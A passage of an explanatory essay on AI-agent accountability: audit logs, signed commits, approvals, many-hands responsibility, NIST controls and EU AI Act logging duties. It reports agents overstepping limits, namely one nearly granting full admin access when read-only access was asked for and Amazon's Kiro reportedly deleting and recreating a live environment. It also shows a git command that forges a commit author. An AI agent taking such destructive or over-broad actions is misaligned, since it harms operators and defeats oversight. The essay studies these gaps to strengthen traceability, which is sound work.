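Judging a single command is easier than working out everything a policy allows. When Vatsa and colleagues gave language models AWS policies and asked whether particular requests would succeed, the reasoning models were right 59 to 68% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because half of the requests were meant to succeed. The models dated from around 2025, such as Grok 3, and current ones may do much better. Yan had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read descriptions of tools and label what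 each could do, so that software could apply a user's rules. In a simulation of "never" rules, its mistakes would have let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked, though many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous.

For this part of the review, a company can have a solver calculate what has changed, as PolicySummarizer does, and use a model only to explain the result. A model can also compare the change with its stated purpose. Inside Anthropic, the automatic check stopped an agent that had been asked to set up read-only access to billing data and was about to grant full administrative control. The check could catch the mismatch because someone had stated what the access was for. With the edit to the refund ban, an AI reviewer could notice that the title describes a stricter check while the rule allows more refunds. It couldn't tell which one was wrong, so it would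 have to ask the support manager.

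## Can an agent's action be traced to the person who allowed it?

Suppose the finance lead approves the edit titled "Stricter check on old orders", and the shop merges it. Three weeks later, the agent refunds $80 for a kettle that a customer bought 45 days earlier. The shop doesn't want to refund orders that old, and an auditor finds the payment and asks who allowed it.

To answer, the auditor has to connect six records:

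| Record | What it must contain | How the chain can break there |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The conversation, the agent, the model's exact version and the inputs | Several agents share one login, or the harness deletes old conversations |
| Decision log | The full request, the answer and the rules that produced it | The agent reached the payment service without going through the gateway |
| Policy version | An identifier for the exact rules the engine had loaded | Somebody changed the rules in a web console |
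| Commit | The change, its author and the time | The author's name is false, or the author only pasted the text |
| Approval | Who approved which version of the change | The author added to the change after the approval |
| Stated reason | Why the shop wanted the change | The message is missing or wrong |

The tool call, decision log and policy version connect the refund to a set of rules. The commit, the approval and the reason connect those rules to people. The records usually sit in different systems, so each one needs an identifier that leads to the next. An entry in the decision log could look like this:

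```
{
  "time": "2026-10-14T15:02:11Z",
  "requestId": "r-40917",
  "conversation": "c-58213",
  "agent": "refund-agent-7",
  "action": "IssueRefund",
  "order": "1067",
  "context": { "amount": 80, "orderAgeDays": 45 },
  "answer": "allow",
  "rules": ["refund-own-tenant"],
  "policyCommit": "9f3c1e7"
}
```

The auditor can use the conversation number to find the customer's messages and the tool call. The payment service should store the same request number so the auditor can check whether the money moved. The last line identifies the commit from which the engine loaded its rules. This identifier is safer than a label such as "version 12", which someone could keep after changing the rules, because Git calculates it from the contents of the files, the commit message, the author's name and the previous commit's identifier.

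The entry also has to include the order's age as the engine received it. With only the order number, an auditor looking up the order in the spring would have to work out how old it was on the day of the refund, and wouldn't notice if the gateway had sent the wrong age.

Someone with access to the log's server could still alter an entry, so Madatha proposes a hash-chained log. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the shop should also regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside the team.

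### The log can lead to the wrong person

The log entry lists only `refund-own-tenant`, the permit rule for refunds under $500. If the auditor looks up its lines with Git's blame feature, they will find the platform engineer who wrote them a year ago and had nothing to do with the mistake. The employee had narrowed the forbid rule for refunds on old orders, and the log doesn't list forbid rules that don't apply to a request. The log entry would be the same if somebody had deleted that forbid rule.

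The auditor can find the right change by replaying the request:

1. Take the request from the log, with its amount and the order's age.
2. Run it against the version of the policy that was in force, to confirm that the engine answers allow.
3. Run it against an older version that answers deny.
4. Try the version halfway between the two, and keep halving the gap until two neighboring versions give different answers.

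To find the edit that allowed a refund, an auditor can run a binary search for two consecutive versions of the policy where the first denies the refund and the second allows it. The second version contains the edit. With 200 versions, this means testing about eight. If the policy has been loosened and tightened several times, the search finds one of the edits that allowed the refund but not necessarily the latest, so the auditor would also have to check the versions after it.

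A replay works because Rego and Cedar give the same answer to the same request under the same rules. If the 30-day limit had been a sentence in the system prompt, the auditor could only run the old and new prompts many times and compare how often the agent paid. That could show that the edit made such refunds more likely, but not that it caused this one.

### What the name on a commit proves

The replay leads to a commit with an author's name on it. Git takes that name from a setting on the author's own computer, and it doesn't check it. Anyone could type this:

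```
git -c user.name="Finance Lead" \
    -c user.email="finance@shop.example" \
    commit -m "Raise refund limit"
```

GitHub matches commits to accounts by email address, so it may show the finance lead's profile picture next to this change. GitHub requires a login to upload commits and records which account uploaded them, but that record isn't part of the commit, so a copy of the repository doesn't include it.

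Signing commits partly closes this gap. The author creates two linked keys, keeps the private one and gives GitHub the public one. For each commit, Git uses the private key to calculate a signature from the commit's contents, including the author's name and the identifier of the commit before it. GitHub checks the signature with the public key and, if it is valid, marks the commit as verified. An administrator can block unsigned commits from the main branch.

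A valid signature shows that someone with the private key made exactly this commit, but not that the person understood the change or had the authority to make it. When a team uses GitHub's option to squash a pull request's commits into one, GitHub creates a new commit and signs it with its own key. The original signature then remains only on the old commits, which the team may have deleted.

Approvals are easier to lose than commits because GitHub keeps them in its own database. If the shop moves to another hosting service and copies only the Git repository, it keeps the record of who wrote each line but may lose the record of who approved it. An approval can also apply to changes the approver never saw. Unless an administrator turns on a setting that cancels old approvals, an author can get a harmless change approved, add another line, and merge both.

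### When an agent wrote the change

A coding agent usually runs on a developer's computer with that developer's Git settings, so its commits carry the developer's name. If the agent can use the developer's signing key, its commits also carry the developer's valid signature. Some agents add a line to the commit message that lists them as co-author, but that line is plain text that anyone can delete or forge.

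The shop could give its coding agent a separate account, so that an auditor can tell the agent's commits from the developer's. But then, if a developer asks the agent for a change and approves the agent's pull request, GitHub shows two names even though only one person has looked at the change. The shop should therefore record who asked for the change and require approval from somebody else.

Copied rules have a similar weakness, because blame shows only the employee who pasted them. In Madatha's study, about three quarters of the pairs of identical configuration files belonged to different organizations, so the person who chose the original limit may work for another company and have no duty to explain it to the shop. If the employee notes the source in the commit message, a later reader knows that nobody at the shop wrote the rule, though the employee is still responsible for deciding to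 use it.

### Many hands

Even an unbroken chain leads to several people. One employee edited the ban, the finance lead approved the edit, an engineer wrote the permit rule, and a manager decided that an agent should issue refunds.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this difficulty "the problem of many hands", a phrase she took from political theory. We usually blame a person who both caused a harm and was at fault. When many people build a system, each may have made only a small, understandable mistake, so no one meets both conditions. Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The software had errors, the machine lacked hardware safeguards that might have stopped the overdoses, and the testing was inadequate. Nissenbaum worried that people would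 come to accept that nobody has to answer for harm from computers, a conclusion she didn't draw herself.

Bovens, whose definition of accountability requires an actor and a forum the actor answers to, listed four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. It can treat the organization as a single actor, hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below, hold any member responsible for the whole group, or judge each person by their own contribution. Only the last needs a detailed version history. A customer seeking a refund or a regulator seeking to impose a fine can hold the shop itself responsible.

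It is tempting to make the approver answer for everything, since the finance lead had the power to stop the edit and their name is easy to find. But the title was wrong, the diff showed one longer condition, and experiments suggest that many reviewers would have missed the effect. If the shop punished the finance lead for that, future approvers would probably refuse more changes, without understanding them any better. It would be fairer to ask each person about what they could have known:

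- The employee who wrote the edit should explain why the title says the opposite of what the rule does.
- The finance lead should explain whether they asked which refunds would change, and whether the shop wanted those refunds.
- The head of the platform team should explain why a pull request that widened the agent's permissions reached the finance lead without a semantic diff.

Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, prefers to name one owner for the result. In an interview for *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Nandakumara said that the business leader who approved the agent's use should own the outcome, while the head of security owns the limits on what it can access and how quickly someone can stop it. Nandakumara also said that financial regulators in Britain and Australia already expect companies to name a person accountable for what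 AI does. A named owner can't claim that the decision was somebody else's, but can say little about why the ban was edited without having seen the edit. The shop would still need the version history to find out.

### An unauthorized change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

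xAI could give the time to within minutes, so it must have had some record of the edit. It didn't disclose who made it, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The company already had a code review process for prompt changes, and the person had got around it. So the process described what employees were supposed to do, but no software made it impossible to do otherwise. In the terms used for the shop's refund rules, the prompt was reviewable inside the company, but the review wasn't binding.

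xAI answered for the incident as a company, in a post from its official account. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone inside had to explain themselves. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

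xAI also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and invited the public to comment on every change. This lets outsiders compare versions, which they couldn't do before. It would not necessarily have exposed the edit of May 14. A person who bypasses the review of the live prompt has no reason to update the public copy, and a reader on GitHub can't check which text the running system uses. xAI could narrow this gap if its servers accepted only a prompt that came from an approved commit, and if it published the commit identifier with each reply.

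Such an identifier would also help explain individual answers. When Grok cast doubt on the historical consensus about how many people died in the Holocaust, xAI at first didn't clarify whether the May 14 change was responsible, according to The Decoder (2025). If each reply had included the prompt's version, anyone could have seen whether Grok was using the altered prompt when it gave that answer, though not whether the prompt caused it.

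Publication doesn't oblige xAI to explain its changes, either. Journalists and users can ask why a line changed, and their criticism can hurt the company's reputation, but xAI has promised only to let them review changes and give feedback.

### Amazon's outage and the Kiro agent

In December 2025, an AWS service had an outage while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause.

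According to The Standard's summary of the newspaper's account, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. They described AWS's unpublished internal report on the cause.

In its statement, Amazon calls the interruption brief, without giving its duration, and blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. Amazon traces the problem to a misconfigured role, a set of access rights that a person or program can use, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

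On both accounts, the agent could do more than somebody had intended, and no colleague had to approve before it acted. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, The Decoder reports. The newspaper's sources said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineer didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

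"User error" could refer to the engineer who let Kiro work unattended or to whoever set up the role, perhaps long before, and each would have a different decision to explain. A version history of the role could separate them by showing who widened the access and when. A log of the agent's actions would show what it did with that access, but if Kiro used the engineer's login, the log might not distinguish the agent's commands from the engineer's.

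Afterward, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Peer review would be a reasonable response whether the outage was caused by user error or by the agent, since a colleague might notice either a badly configured role or an agent's plan to delete something. According to The Decoder, though, the new steps are hard to reconcile with the claim that the outage was simply user error. The peer review requirement suggests that AWS considered the earlier approval process too weak.

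Amazon says its staff review incidents together in its Correction of Error process. This may be a real accountability forum if the reviewers can question the engineers and their managers and impose consequences. The public has only the company's word for the cause, and no individual has answered for it publicly. Amazon also told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with them. An outsider would need the internal report and figures for comparable work without AI to judge these claims.

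### What auditors and regulators ask for

Auditors had asked for records of configuration changes long before companies used agents. A common starting point is SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from NIST, the US government's standards agency. Federal agencies have to use it, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. It wasn't written for agents, but several controls fit the shop's refund rules:

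| Control | What it asks for | What a repository or decision log can supply | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-3, configuration change control | Review changes with security in mind, document the decisions and keep the records | Pull requests with comments and approvals | Changes made in consoles, and by clicks on permission prompts |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Allow only authorized people to make changes | Protected branches and required owners | Limits on who can edit the running gateway directly |
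| AC-5, separation of duties | Divide duties so that one person can't misuse them alone | Approval by someone other than the author | Proof that two accounts belong to two people |
| AU-3, content of audit records | Record what happened, when, where, with what outcome, and who was involved | Entries in the decision log | Whether the payment went through |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Strong evidence that a person, or a process acting for them, did something | Signed commits | Proof that the agent didn't use the person's key |

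Under the catalog, each organization decides which changes it will control. If the shop's list covers servers and networks but omits the agent's system prompt, anyone could edit the prompt without violating the shop's procedure. Auditors who use NIST's methods also interview staff and test systems, so a well-kept repository alone might not satisfy them. They could ask the finance lead to explain the edit to the ban.

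In Europe, the AI Act will require records from companies that use high-risk AI. Under Article 12, whose text artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organizations that use such a system. They must:

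- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
- cooperate with the authorities

These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in 2026. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they apply from December 2, 2027, to systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The EU delayed the duties partly because technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act*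 (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list customer refunds. If the shop also used an agent to screen job applicants, that agent would be high-risk. The engine's decision log could supply part of what Article 12 requires for the screening agent, but it records only tool calls, so an agent that ranks applicants in a written answer would need a separate log of its answers.

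Article 12 doesn't generally require logs to identify the person who allowed an action. The exception is certain biometric systems, whose logs must identify who verified the results. A company could therefore keep complete logs and still be unable to say who approved a permission. The repository provides that information, as long as each log entry includes the policy's commit identifier. However, companies may have to keep the logs for only six months. If an auditor asks about a decision after eight months, the repository still shows who approved the rule, but the company may have deleted the record of what the agent did.

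A repository can't show that oversight takes place, either. In an article on what deployers will need to prove, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". It says the evidence is a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, how a problem reaches someone more senior, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The shop could keep most of these in a short document next to the rules in its repository. An auditor would still want to see an example of the reviewer stopping something.

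The amended Act also creates something close to Bovens's forum. For the AI systems it directly supervises, the EU's AI Office can inspect a company's records in any medium, ask staff for oral or written explanations, and record the answers. It can fine the company and order it to correct a violation. To compel a company to answer, it can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover. If an inspector asked why a limit had changed, a commit message with a clear reason would be useful evidence, and an employee could have to explain the change in person.

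According to Madatha, NIST's center for AI standards also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, covering agents' identity, authorization, monitoring and ability to work together. NIST doesn't regulate companies, so the initiative itself imposes no duties. Repositories and decision logs need the most help with identity, because a log can only record the identity it receives. If five agents and a developer share one login, the logs can't show which of them acted. If each agent had its own identity, tied to the person or team it acts for, an auditor examining a tool call would have a name to start from.

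### How many companies can trace their agents?

*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, which Illumio published in October 2026. Seventy percent said AI at their organizations could now decide and do things that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

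An organization would count toward the 70% even if it had stopped requiring approval for only one kind of minor decision. The 49% is based on what respondents believed about their own employers, and some of the 49% might find gaps if they tried to trace a particular action. The answers also depended heavily on the question. Zorz reports that 84% said yes when asked only whether they had visibility into how AI accesses data and systems. Illumio sells products that restrict which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits if companies worry about what their agents can reach.

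In *AI agents are joyriding through production environments*, Wagner (2026) reports a similar finding from a survey by another security company, Palo Alto Networks. The survey found companies letting agents change code and live systems without being able to trace the agents or stop them quickly.

Neither survey result shows how many companies could name the person who approved an agent's permission, which is harder than listing what the agent did. Many companies may have no explicit permission to trace. In Illumio's survey, 69% agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only 25% chose defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Nandakumara says this is because companies find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better,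 but rarely do.

The survey also found that 26% of respondents were comfortable with AI granting or revoking access permissions without supervision. At a company that allows this, an auditor who traced a wrongful refund to an agent might find that another agent had given it permission to issue refunds. The auditor would then have to find out who had allowed that second agent to grant permissions, and whether anyone had recorded the decision.
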